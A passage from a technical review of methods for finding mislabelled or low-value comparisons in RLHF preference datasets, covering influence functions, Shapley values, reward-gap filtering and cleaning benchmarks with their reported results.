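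Shortening the gradients took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. A developer who keeps the shortened gradients can therefore try a new reference set without processing the training data again. DataInf alone took 29 hours, and its scores had correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with those computed from the shortened gradients.

### Finding length bias and flattery

Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions can detect two biases that raters may share, one towards longer answers and one towards flattering ones. For each test, they took 15,000 comparisons from the HH dataset. In one set, they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In the other, they flipped 4.17% so that the more sycophantic response won. They used two language models to judge which response agreed with or flattered the user more.

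They then trained a reward model on each set, starting from the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B. For length bias, the reference set was 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter response had won. For flattery, it was 171 comparisons in which the less sycophantic one had won. The table gives each method's AUC (0.5 is chance):

| Score | Length bias | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
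| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the responses | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the nearest reference examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the reference set as a whole | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Influence functions also did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given a few examples and judged the responses directly. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found 5 percentage points more of the length errors and 15 points more of the flattery errors than GPT-4o did. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones might do much better.

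Much of the success in the length test came from the reference set, which contained only comparisons that the shorter response had won and so was bound to count against labels favouring longer responses. A cruder rule, flagging every comparison that the longer response won, finds all the planted errors. If shorter responses originally won 43% of the time, as in the held-out data, this rule's AUC is about 0.70. Only influence functions have a higher AUC in the table, which suggests that they detected more than length.

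A developer would still have to recheck about 5,500 of the 15,000 comparisons to find 80% of the planted length errors, and only about 14% of the rechecked comparisons would be planted errors. Some of the others would be mistakes already in the HH dataset.

When Min and colleagues used a reference set in which the longer response had won, the AUC fell to 0.202. The scores were still informative, but they tended to rank comparisons in the wrong order. When the reference set was 145 comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, in which the shorter response had won, the AUC was 0.620. The reference set's content mattered more than its size, since detection of length bias stopped improving at about 50 comparisons.

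### Real errors and retraining

The more important test used the original HH labels. Min and colleagues took the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence scores and another 100 at random. Four people, two of them co-authors, chose the more helpful and honest response in each, without seeing the original label.

| Comparisons | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with the length reference set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
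| Random, from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged with the flattery reference set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Checking flagged labels found errors 3.6 times as fast as checking random labels in the length test, and 1.7 times as fast in the flattery test. The reviewers weren't told to prefer short answers, so the result doesn't just reflect the reference set's bias. A random sample of comparisons won by the longer response would have been a fairer control, because those labels may be wrong more often than average.

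Flipping all 100 flagged labels in the length test would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38.

Min and colleagues automatically flipped labels in the sets with planted errors, then retrained the reward models. The results for flattery were encouraging. The last column combines the two test groups, weighted by size.

| Training labels | Accuracy where the less flattering response won | Accuracy where the more flattering response won | Overall |
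|---|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| After flipping the most harmful 6.26% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

Flipping labels gave better overall accuracy than using the original data, perhaps because it also corrected some of the raters' own mistakes. But the less flattering group was also the reference set for the influence scores, so its measured gain is probably too high.

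The results for length are hard to interpret. Flipping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on comparisons where the shorter response had won, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% where the longer one had won. Overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%. The model trained on the original labels also scored 49%, so none of these reward models did better than guessing on the full held-out set.

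Influence scores could also help raters change their habits. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had scored responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert and a simulated novice chose between responses by weighting these scores differently. The researchers split the novice's 8,218 comparisons into a more harmful and a less harmful half, judged by their influence on 432 of the expert's comparisons. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two halves by these scores, and replaced the novice's weights with the classifier's.

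The novice's agreement with the expert rose 15.8 points from an average of 73%, and the reward model's accuracy rose 2.2 points. Real raters would be harder to correct because they may disagree about how correct a response is as well as how much correctness matters.

### Why middling scores can be the most useful

A comparison with a very high score isn't necessarily worth keeping, although a low score is a reason to recheck the label. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models with DPO on 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They scored each comparison by the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of 3,000 reference comparisons. This score is an influence function without the Hessian and with the sign reversed, so that helpful comparisons get high scores.

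They divided the comparisons into three equal groups by score and continued training on each group separately. On 300 test comparisons, the groups had very different effects:

- With the lowest-scoring third, the test loss rose and the models came to favour the rejected responses on average.
- With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin in favour of the preferred responses grew.
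- With the highest-scoring third, the average margin kept growing, but the test loss fell at first and then rose.

The last result looks contradictory because a larger margin normally means a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models widened the margins on a few comparisons while narrowing them on many others. Raising a margin from 5 to 10 barely reduces the loss, but lowering one from 1 to −1 increases it by 1.

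They attribute this to the reference set. Preferences are subjective, so a comparison that matches the reference gradient very closely may be fitting quirks of that set. Another possible reason is the missing interaction term. If the highest-scoring comparisons are similar, each looks valuable alone, but together they push the model too far in one direction.

Their remedy is the truncated influence function, which keeps only comparisons whose scores fall between a lower and an upper cutoff. Exact scores for 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours with a model of only one billion parameters, so they also propose two substitutes that need no gradients:

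- The loss difference is the comparison's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the reference set. A large difference means that learning from the reference set also helps with this comparison.
- The implicit reward margin is the DPO score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. It shows how strongly the current model already agrees with the label.

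The selection rule keeps comparisons in the middle range of both measures. Scoring the same 5,000 comparisons this way took five minutes, and the exact method also selected 70 to 77% of the comparisons the rule kept.

The table gives results on AlpacaEval, a set of test prompts, for models trained with DPO. Each figure is how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one the same model gave before preference training, adjusted for length.

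| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 78.4% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| A random share | 75.9% | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| The same share, chosen by an outside reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| The same share, chosen by the two substitutes | 87.1% | 71.5% | 85.2% |

The share was 64% for the two larger models and 56% for Pythia. Llama gained an average of 8.8 points over training on all the data, across four sets of prompts. On Pythia, exact truncated influence scores gave about the same results as the substitutes.

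Most of the discarded comparisons probably weren't mislabelled. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama only on the discarded comparisons, it still beat the model they started from 61 to 64% of the time on three sets of prompts. The rule is therefore a way to choose training data, and a developer looking for errors should still begin with the lowest scores. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so the results may differ for human raters.

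Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a comparison depends on the model. The comparisons selected for different models overlapped only partly, and more within the Pythia family than between families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores, which do not depend on the model being trained, raised Llama's result on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen's at 63.8%. This fits the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a label's value depends on the margin. A developer who changes the base model should therefore recalculate the scores.

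### Tracing a bad answer to its training comparisons

Sometimes a developer wants to know which comparisons caused a bad answer from the finished model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, reason that the model gives such an answer because the reward model scores it too highly. They look for the comparisons responsible by using the reward model's features, the numbers that its last layer turns into a score.

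The method represents each training comparison by the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Training raises the scores of these differences. If a weighted average of several differences equals the features of the bad answer, those comparisons together account for its high score. The search starts with the comparison closest to the bad answer and adds others until such an average exists. If no weighted average of the training data can match the answer exactly, the method uses the closest average.

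For the correction, Liu and colleagues first train the reward model to give the identified labels a lower probability. They then train the language model to score well under the new reward model on the prompts that produced bad answers, while keeping it close to its old behaviour on the other prompts. They report that this improves models already trained with RLHF.

The explanation matches a single response against differences between two responses, which is questionable. Adding the same constant to every response's features would leave the differences unchanged, and the reward model would rank responses as before. But the bad answer's features would change, so the search could identify different comparisons. The method also doesn't check whether the labels it identifies are wrong. A rater may have correctly preferred a flawed answer to a worse one, and unlearning that choice would remove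 useful information.

### Scores without a backward pass

Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *For-Value*, reduce the cost further by using only a forward pass, the computation that a model performs to make predictions. Their score compares a reference answer with a training answer, token by token:

score = Σ_k Σ_m (e_k · e_m) × (h_k · h_m)

Here k runs over the tokens of the reference answer and m over those of the training answer. The list h is the model's internal representation just before it predicts a token. The list e is its prediction error, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is 1 for the actual token or 0 for any other, minus the probability the model gave that token. Tokens that the model predicts confidently have small errors, so they contribute little.

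This is the ghost dot product for the network's last layer. The error signals in that layer can be computed directly from the predictions, so no backward pass is needed. For-Value is therefore close to a first-order in-run value for a single step at the start of fine-tuning, with the earlier layers left out.

Deng and colleagues tested error detection on cat and dog photographs with half of the labels flipped. With a three-billion-parameter model, For-Value had an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.770 for the best influence function and 0.719 for gradient dot products. With an 11-billion-parameter model, For-Value had an AUC of 0.995, compared with 1.000 for the influence functions. When half the labels are wrong, the training set can't show which label is right, so all of that information has to come from the reference examples and the pretrained model.

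They also used the scores to choose training data for medical questions from 5,000 examples, 40% of which they had corrupted by inserting or deleting words. Training on the top 10% gave 62.4% average accuracy on five tests, compared with 60.3% for the best gradient method and 59.8% before training. Scoring took 0.8 hours instead of two to five.

None of these tests used preference comparisons, but the same idea extends to a reward model. Its last layer multiplies a response's features by a fixed list of weights, so the last-layer dot product between reference comparison v and training comparison i is

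score = (1 − p_v)(1 − p_i) × (difference in features for v) · (difference in features for i)

Each difference is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, and p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The score is negative when training on the two labels would change the last layer's weights in opposite directions. A developer could calculate the scores for a whole dataset in about the time it takes to run the reward model over it once, then compare them with full gradient scores on a small sample. The method would work only if the features already reflect answer quality, which is doubtful before the reward model has had some training.

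## Shapley values for whole preference datasets

A developer can calculate a Shapley value for anything they can add to a training set or leave out of it. In Ghorbani and Zou's definition, a data source can be a single input with its label or a set of such pairs. With human feedback, a data source could be one comparison, all the comparisons from one rater, or a whole dataset.

Suppose a developer has 15,000 comparisons from 100 raters, divided into nine datasets:

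| Unit | Number of units | Non-empty subsets | Training runs for one random order | Possible reasons for a low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 15,000 | a number with 4,516 digits | 15,000 | Wrong label, redundancy |
| Rater | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 100 | Carelessness, unusual tastes, few comparisons |
| Dataset | 9 | 511 | 9 | Poor labelling, unhelpful prompts, small size |

If each training run takes an hour, going through one random order takes 20 months for comparisons, about four days for raters and nine hours for datasets. The developer could train on all 511 combinations of datasets in three weeks. But all the labels in a unit share one value, so individual errors are harder to find in larger units.

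### Values for individual raters

Rater values should be good at identifying raters whose labels are mostly wrong, such as someone who misread the instructions and always picked the worse response. They would miss occasional mistakes, because a rater who makes 15 mistakes in 150 comparisons probably still improves the model and so gets a positive value.

No published study appears to have calculated Shapley values for individual raters of preference comparisons. The closest work may be *WeShap* (2024), which values automatic labelling rules, like those in HERALD, by how much they improve the accuracy of a model trained on their labels. Like a rater, a rule labels many examples and can repeat the same mistake.

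*The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (2021) describes a test with 20 small decision trees that vote on each prediction. Adding noise to the predictions of half the trees lowered their average Shapley value, even when the amount of noise was negligible. Shapley values might expose careless raters in the same way if several people label every comparison. With only one rater per comparison, there are no votes to analyse, so the developer has to train models to measure what each rater adds.

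Other researchers have estimated what each contributor's data is worth in order to pay them. In *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (2019), workers supply data and recruit other workers. The ordinary Shapley value gives them the wrong incentives, presumably because a recruit with similar data would reduce the recruiter's share. The paper instead divides the credit among the first layer of workers before considering anyone they recruited. This would be a poor way to find bad labels, because a late recruit whose correct labels duplicate earlier ones would get almost nothing. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) values the contributions of people who supply data for image generators, also in order to pay them. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) is closer to data cleaning. It values participants who train a shared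 model together, partly to give noisy or malicious ones less weight.

Apart from legitimate disagreement, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that preference raters are hard to assess because the finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one person's effort. This is a serious problem for Shapley values. If training on 100 raters' comparisons raises a reward model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, the average rater is worth 0.15 percentage points. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points because of random choices in training. Reducing the typical error in a rater's estimated value to 0.05 points would then take about 200 random orders, or 20,000 training runs.

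### Nine training runs instead of 511

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed method for preference datasets. Tamine and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into nine datasets by the source of their prompts. One contains prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT, and another contains questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each prompt, they took the highest-rated response as preferred and the lowest-rated as rejected.

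Their method trains the language model on one dataset after another. The model trained on the first dataset becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the second, whereas ordinary DPO uses the original model as the reference throughout. So the loss on the second dataset depends only on how the model changes after training on the first. If training always reaches the exact minimum of the loss, each dataset changes the difference in log-probability between two responses by a fixed amount, whatever the model learned before. These changes therefore add up, and the order of the datasets makes no difference.

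A model trained on one dataset alone therefore contains all the information needed about that dataset. For a combination S of datasets, the score of response y to prompt x is

score_S(x, y) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log π_i(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over the datasets in S, π₀ is the base model, and π_i is the model trained only on dataset i. The score equals the log-probability of the response under a model trained on the whole combination, plus a constant. This constant is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels when the developer compares them.

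Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and A is better. The base model gives A a probability of 0.6. Training on dataset 1 alone raises this to 0.9, and training on dataset 2 alone lowers it to 0.4.

| Datasets | Exponential of the score for A | Exponential of the score for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
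| Both | 0.6 × (0.9/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 0.6 | 0.4 × (0.1/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.15 | 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 |

The last row requires no further training. If the utility is the probability of A, dataset 1 adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Dataset 2 lowers the probability by 0.2 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its value is −0.15. The two values add up to 0.2, the gain from 0.6 to 0.8.

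With nine datasets, the developer trains nine models and calculates the other 502 combinations from their scores. Switching from the Shapley value to Data Banzhaf or another semivalue takes no extra training, because only the weights on the combinations change.

### Where the assumption fails

The identity requires each dataset to determine the score difference between any two responses to any prompt, which real datasets don't do. A dataset of TruthfulQA questions has no comparisons for a ShareGPT prompt, so many models that behave differently on that prompt would fit the dataset equally well. The change in the model's behaviour on that prompt depends on how the network generalises, which the theory doesn't cover.

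Exact optimisation is also impossible with DPO when every label for a pair of responses is the same, because the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between them. Tamine and colleagues ran their main experiments with identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss instead and aims for a finite gap. For a pair of responses whose labels are wrong with probability e, the loss is smallest when the change in the log-probability gap is

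(1 − 2e) / (2β)

With β = 0.1, as in their experiments, this is 5 if all the labels are right and 3 if 20% are wrong.

Adding up the datasets' effects differs from training on all the data at once, which developers usually do. Suppose 900 comparisons in one dataset favour A over B, and 100 in another favour B. Exact IPO training on the pooled data changes the gap by 4 in favour of A. Training on the two datasets in sequence changes it by +5 and then by −5, so their effects cancel. A small dataset of reversed labels could therefore look far more harmful than it would be in pooled training. The problem should be less severe in real training, which stops well before the exact optimum and takes more steps on larger datasets.

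### Tests of the reconstruction

Tamine and colleagues tested how well the identity holds in practice with four base models, the smallest being SmolLM with 135 million parameters. They trained each model on three, six and all nine datasets, in three orders. They then measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses on 512 held-out comparisons.

As a benchmark, they measured how much the gaps varied when they repeated the same training with different random seeds. Reordering the datasets changed the gaps by up to about twice that much, and the reconstructed scores differed from the trained models' scores by a similar amount. Results with DPO on the two smallest models were similar.

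That is encouraging, but the benchmark is easy to meet. For SmolLM trained on all nine datasets, gaps differed between repeated runs by as much as 0.9 on average, and an error of twice that size changes the odds between two responses by a factor of six. Random variation also partly cancels out over many prompts, while a reconstruction error could favour the same dataset every time.

An earlier version of the paper used an even more generous benchmark, comparing the effect of reversing the order of two datasets with the effect of training on them at all. It used DPO and five pairs of datasets. Reversing the order changed SmolLM's preference gaps by only 1.4% as much as training did. For Qwen2.5, with 500 million parameters, the figure was 14.8% on average and 35.9% for the worst pair. Even against this benchmark, the figure for Qwen2.5 was 51% when measured by how far the models' output probabilities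 differed.

These tests cover response scores for three of the 511 combinations, not the Shapley values. Checking the values directly would be feasible with fewer datasets, since four datasets have only 15 combinations.

Tamine and colleagues also compared sequential with pooled training, using IPO on SmolLM:

| Datasets | Mean difference in gaps, sequential and pooled | Mean difference between repeated runs | Comparisons ranked differently by the two methods |
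|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 3.0% |

The two methods gave similar models, so sequential training seems a reasonable stand-in here. But the difference grew faster than the random variation as they added datasets, and they tested only the smallest model. The low rate of disagreement may also be weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because preference training often leaves most rankings of complete responses unchanged. Even the untrained model might have ranked most pairs the same way.

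### Which datasets scored low

To calculate the Shapley values, Tamine and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts from the base model. For each combination of datasets, they picked the response with the highest reconstructed score and rated it with a reward model. They did this with three reward models: a small Skywork model, GRM and UltraRM. The datasets' values varied with the reward model. The paper plots the values for each base model but doesn't give the numbers.

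The earlier version reports more about individual datasets. It used DPO on SmolLM and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. ShareGPT had the highest value for helpfulness and the lowest for harmlessness. Only UltraChat, a set of artificial conversations, was in the top three for both. All nine datasets had negative values for harmlessness, so training on them together made the model more harmful by that measure.

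Those values are less reliable than the later ones. The researchers generated new responses by combining the models' probabilities for each next word. The revised paper explains that this generally doesn't reproduce the combined model, because the right probability for a word depends on everything that could follow it. Choosing among complete responses avoids this problem, but measures only how the datasets change the ranking of the base model's own answers. Many of those answers were probably cut short by the limit of 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

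The researchers also used the earlier values to choose three datasets, then trained new models on them in sequence. Higher scores are better:

| Datasets chosen | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values for helpfulness | −0.382 | 0.316 |
| Highest values for harmlessness | −0.393 | 0.363 |
| Random, average of three choices | −0.402 | 0.346 |

Each selection did best on the measure it was meant to improve. But the gains over random selection were only 1.3 to 1.4 times the standard deviation across just three random selections. Selecting for helpfulness lowered harmlessness by 2.5 standard deviations, more than either gain.

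### A reward model as judge

In this method, the reward model replaces a trusted reference set, so its biases affect the values. If it gives longer answers higher scores, a dataset whose raters shared that bias will get a higher value than one with more careful labels. Using several reward models helps only if they have different biases. UltraRM is especially problematic because its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback, the source of all nine datasets, so it may have learned the same labelling errors that a developer would want to find.

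The nine datasets also differ mainly in their prompts, since UltraFeedback's labels all come from GPT-4's ratings. A low value is therefore more likely to reflect unhelpful prompts than unusually bad labels. A dataset's size also affects its value, because Tamine and colleagues kept the datasets' original proportions.

A low dataset value does not show which comparisons are wrong, or even that any are, and a high value does not mean that the labels are clean. By the IPO formula, a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped at random still moves the model in the right direction, with 60% of the full effect, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons could have a high value and 2,000 wrong labels. To find out whether wrong labels explain a low value, a developer could recheck a random sample from that dataset and another from a high-valued one. If the low-valued dataset has a much higher error rate, scores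 for single comparisons can help decide which of its labels to check next.

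## Whether removing doubtful comparisons improves the trained model

A better detector of wrong labels doesn't always lead to a better model, as earlier sections showed for photographs and purchases. To test whether cleaning helps, a developer would score the comparisons, remove the worst ones and retrain. They would then compare the result with a model trained on all the data and a model trained after removing the same number of comparisons at random. The random removal is needed because training on less data can by itself make a model better or worse.

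The judge should also be independent of the filter. If one reward model selects the comparisons to remove and a similar one grades the results, the trained model may score well only because it has learned biases that the two share. The test examples should be separate from those used for filtering, too. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), for example, uses 100 held-out comparisons to calculate influence and keeps the remaining held-out comparisons for the final test.

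No published study appears to have calculated Data Shapley values for individual comparisons in a modern preference dataset by training models, then removed the lowest-valued comparisons and retrained. Tamine and colleagues valued whole datasets. CMADE's 5.5-point gain came from rated conversations rather than comparisons, and the experiment had no random control. The evidence below is therefore indirect. It can show whether removing comparisons helps, but not whether Shapley values would pick the right ones to remove.

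### The closest test of Shapley values

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, put examples in a language model's prompt instead of training on them. They show the model a conversation with two numbered responses and record the log-probability it gives to the rater's choice. Then, for each of the 15 most similar comparisons, they add that comparison and its label to the start of the prompt and record the change in log-probability.

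Each change is an example's marginal contribution to the empty set, so the method ignores the example's contributions to larger subsets. On HelpSteer2, the changes had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with Shapley values estimated from larger sets of examples in the prompt. But even those Shapley values measure an example's effect on a model that reads it in the prompt, which may differ from its effect on a model trained on it.

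The changes give each comparison two scores. One is its average effect on its neighbours, which corresponds to a Shapley value. The other is its neighbours' average effect on it. Song and colleagues took about 350 comparisons from each end of both rankings in the HH data and asked another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the labels:

| Comparisons checked | Labels the judge considered wrong |
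|---|---|
| Random | 19.7% |
| Lowest effect on neighbours | 19.2% |
| Highest effect on neighbours | 18.0% |
| Lowest effect from neighbours | 32.1% |
| Highest effect from neighbours | 36.6% |

The Shapley-based score did no better than chance. The reverse score was useful at both ends of the ranking, but a comparison's ordinary DPO loss after 600 training steps ranked the errors slightly better, with an AUC of 0.706 against the reverse score's 0.657.

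Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 comparisons with the most extreme reverse scores, had Gemini check them, and trained a nine-billion-parameter model with DPO on four versions of the data. Accuracy is how often the model favoured the labelled response:

| Training data | Accuracy on the HH test set | Accuracy on 142 test comparisons with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 160,490 comparisons | 68.45% | 69.01% |
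| 3,830 confirmed errors removed | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| 8,344 flagged comparisons removed, without using Gemini's verdicts | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| 2,890 labels flipped and 974 comparisons removed | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The gains on the full test set are too small to rely on. A second run of the last version scored 68.55%, so two runs on the same data differed by almost as much as the largest gain. On the 142 corrected comparisons, the largest gain was five more right answers. A follow-up with five runs of each kind, all continuing from the same partly trained model, found a gain of 3.6 points on these comparisons and 0.15 points on the full test set with the same corrections. The researchers used the same scores and judge to find errors in both the training and test data, and they didn't test random removal.

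The effect was small partly because the cleaning reached few of the errors. If the random sample is representative, Gemini would reject about 32,000 training labels, and the researchers found fewer than 4,000 of these. The other comparisons had also already outweighed most of the confirmed errors, because the model, late in training on all the data, favoured the response that the label marked as worse in 59% of them.

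### Filtering by reward gap

A more common filter uses the reward gap, a reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. A large negative gap suggests a reversed label, and a gap near zero suggests a near-tie. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, kept the comparisons with the largest gaps, whatever their sign. They also tested removing comparisons at random from the HH data.

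The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the human-preferred response in the test set. The share of training data kept is in brackets.

| Model and training method | All data | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
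| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The control is necessary because, with Mistral, filtering seems to add 10.7 points, but removing data at random added 4.5. The remaining 6.3 points are about twice the standard error of a difference between two independent samples of 512 prompts.

Lin and colleagues chose the best share of comparisons to remove, for both their filter and random removal, after seeing the results on the test prompts. This probably makes both methods look better than they are. But the filter beat random removal at nearly every share they tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on that choice. The truncated influence function of Zhang and colleagues also beat a random selection of the same size. Random selection may be harder to improve on when developers are choosing which new pairs to label, as the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests.

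This is good evidence for removing near-ties. It is weaker evidence for removing reversed labels, because a comparison with a large negative gap stays in the training set. GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the labels in the fifth of comparisons with the smallest gaps, and with 83% of the labels in the fifth with the largest gaps.

Reward models trained on the filtered and random subsets had similar accuracy on held-out labels, even though the final language models differed clearly. Wu likewise found that accuracy changed little as label errors weakened the reward signal. Song and colleagues measured only how well their models ranked existing responses, so they could have missed an improvement in the answers the models write.

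### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench to test 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. None of the methods uses Shapley values. For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it further with DPO. They scored the final model's answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning.

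The voting methods use six public reward models. One flags a comparison if a majority of the models give the higher score to the response that the rater rejected, and the other flags it only if all six do. The reward-gap method trains eight new reward models on the dataset and flags the comparisons with the lowest average gap, counting negative gaps as lowest. Another method uses GPT-4o to score both responses. The last method in the table doesn't use the labels and keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts.

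| Method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
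| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removal by majority vote was the only method that raised the average score on all four datasets. Of the 52 combinations of cleaning method and dataset, 30 scored lower than no cleaning.

Some of these differences are hard to explain. The unanimous rule removes only comparisons that the majority rule would also remove, presumably those most likely to be wrong. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF the unanimous rule nearly halved the score, while the majority rule raised it by a third. Scores may vary a lot between training runs, and the main results have no error bars.

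The reward-gap results also benefit from tuning. Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% of each dataset and reported the best result. Cleaning raised the average score in only six of those 16 tests. Majority voting has no removal percentage to tune, so its results are more credible.

They also asked GPT-4o to compare answers from the cleaned and original models on 200 prompts, and counted ties in the cleaned model's favour. Under this rule, a cleaned model that was only as good as the original would score 60% if the two tied on a fifth of prompts. On UltraFeedback, the model trained after reward-gap removal won or tied on 68% of prompts despite its lower average reward. People's judgements on 50 HH examples agreed well with GPT-4o's, but both main measures still depend on models that may favour the same kinds of answers as the filters.

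When Yeh and Li replaced DPO with each of seven alternatives, majority-vote removal raised the average score in 26 of 28 tests. In one of the two exceptions, on HelpSteer2, the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. With four other base models, the results depended on the dataset. Removal raised the score for all four on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight tests on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

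The main experiments have no control that removes comparisons at random, and some of the benefit may have little to do with wrong labels. Keeping complex prompts raised the score on three datasets, though only barely on HelpSteer2. The researchers read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged, and many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data.

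Part of the gain could also come from better preferred responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred responses affects DPO much more than the quality of the rejected ones. Removing a comparison between two bad responses could therefore help even if the rater correctly chose the less bad one.

### Removing or flipping

Yeh and Li tried both removing and flipping doubtful comparisons with five detectors on four datasets, and removal had the higher average score in 16 of the 20 cases. Flipping can't fix a poor prompt or two harmful responses. Their training procedure may also make mistaken flips more harmful, because the model first learns to imitate the response labelled as preferred, which after a mistaken flip is the worse one.

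Flipping labels can work when the detector is very precise. Wang and colleagues measured reward gaps with ten reward models and divided held-out HH comparisons by gap into groups of 500. In the group with the lowest gaps, only 16% of the labels matched GPT-4's choices, so flipping them all would raise the match to about 84%. In the group with gaps closest to zero, 54% matched, so flipping would make the labels slightly worse.

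They then flipped the labels of the 10% of training comparisons with the lowest gaps and trained a language model with RLHF. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers 66 times and those of a model trained on the original labels 10 times. On 100 prompts testing helpfulness, each model won 20 times and the rest were ties. They didn't compare flipping with removing the same comparisons.

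### Estimating the noise without trusted labels

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, which looks for wrong labels without a trusted reference set or outside reward models. It multiplies a label's usual weight in training, 1 − p, by p^γ, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice and γ is a constant, usually 2. If p is 0.05 and γ is 2, the weight falls from 0.95 to about 0.002, so a label that the model strongly contradicts has almost no effect.

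After training, the method estimates the share of wrong labels and flags that share of the comparisons, starting with the lowest p. The estimate simplifies to

noise share = 1 − mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(γ+1))

If 80 comparisons have p = 1 and 20 have p = 0, all three means are 0.8 and the estimate is 1 − 0.8 = 20%, which is correct. But the formula measures how much the probabilities vary. If half the comparisons are clear, with p = 0.9, and half are near-ties, with p = 0.5, the estimate with γ = 2 is 1 − 0.7 × 0.53 / 0.427, or about 13%, even if all the labels are right.

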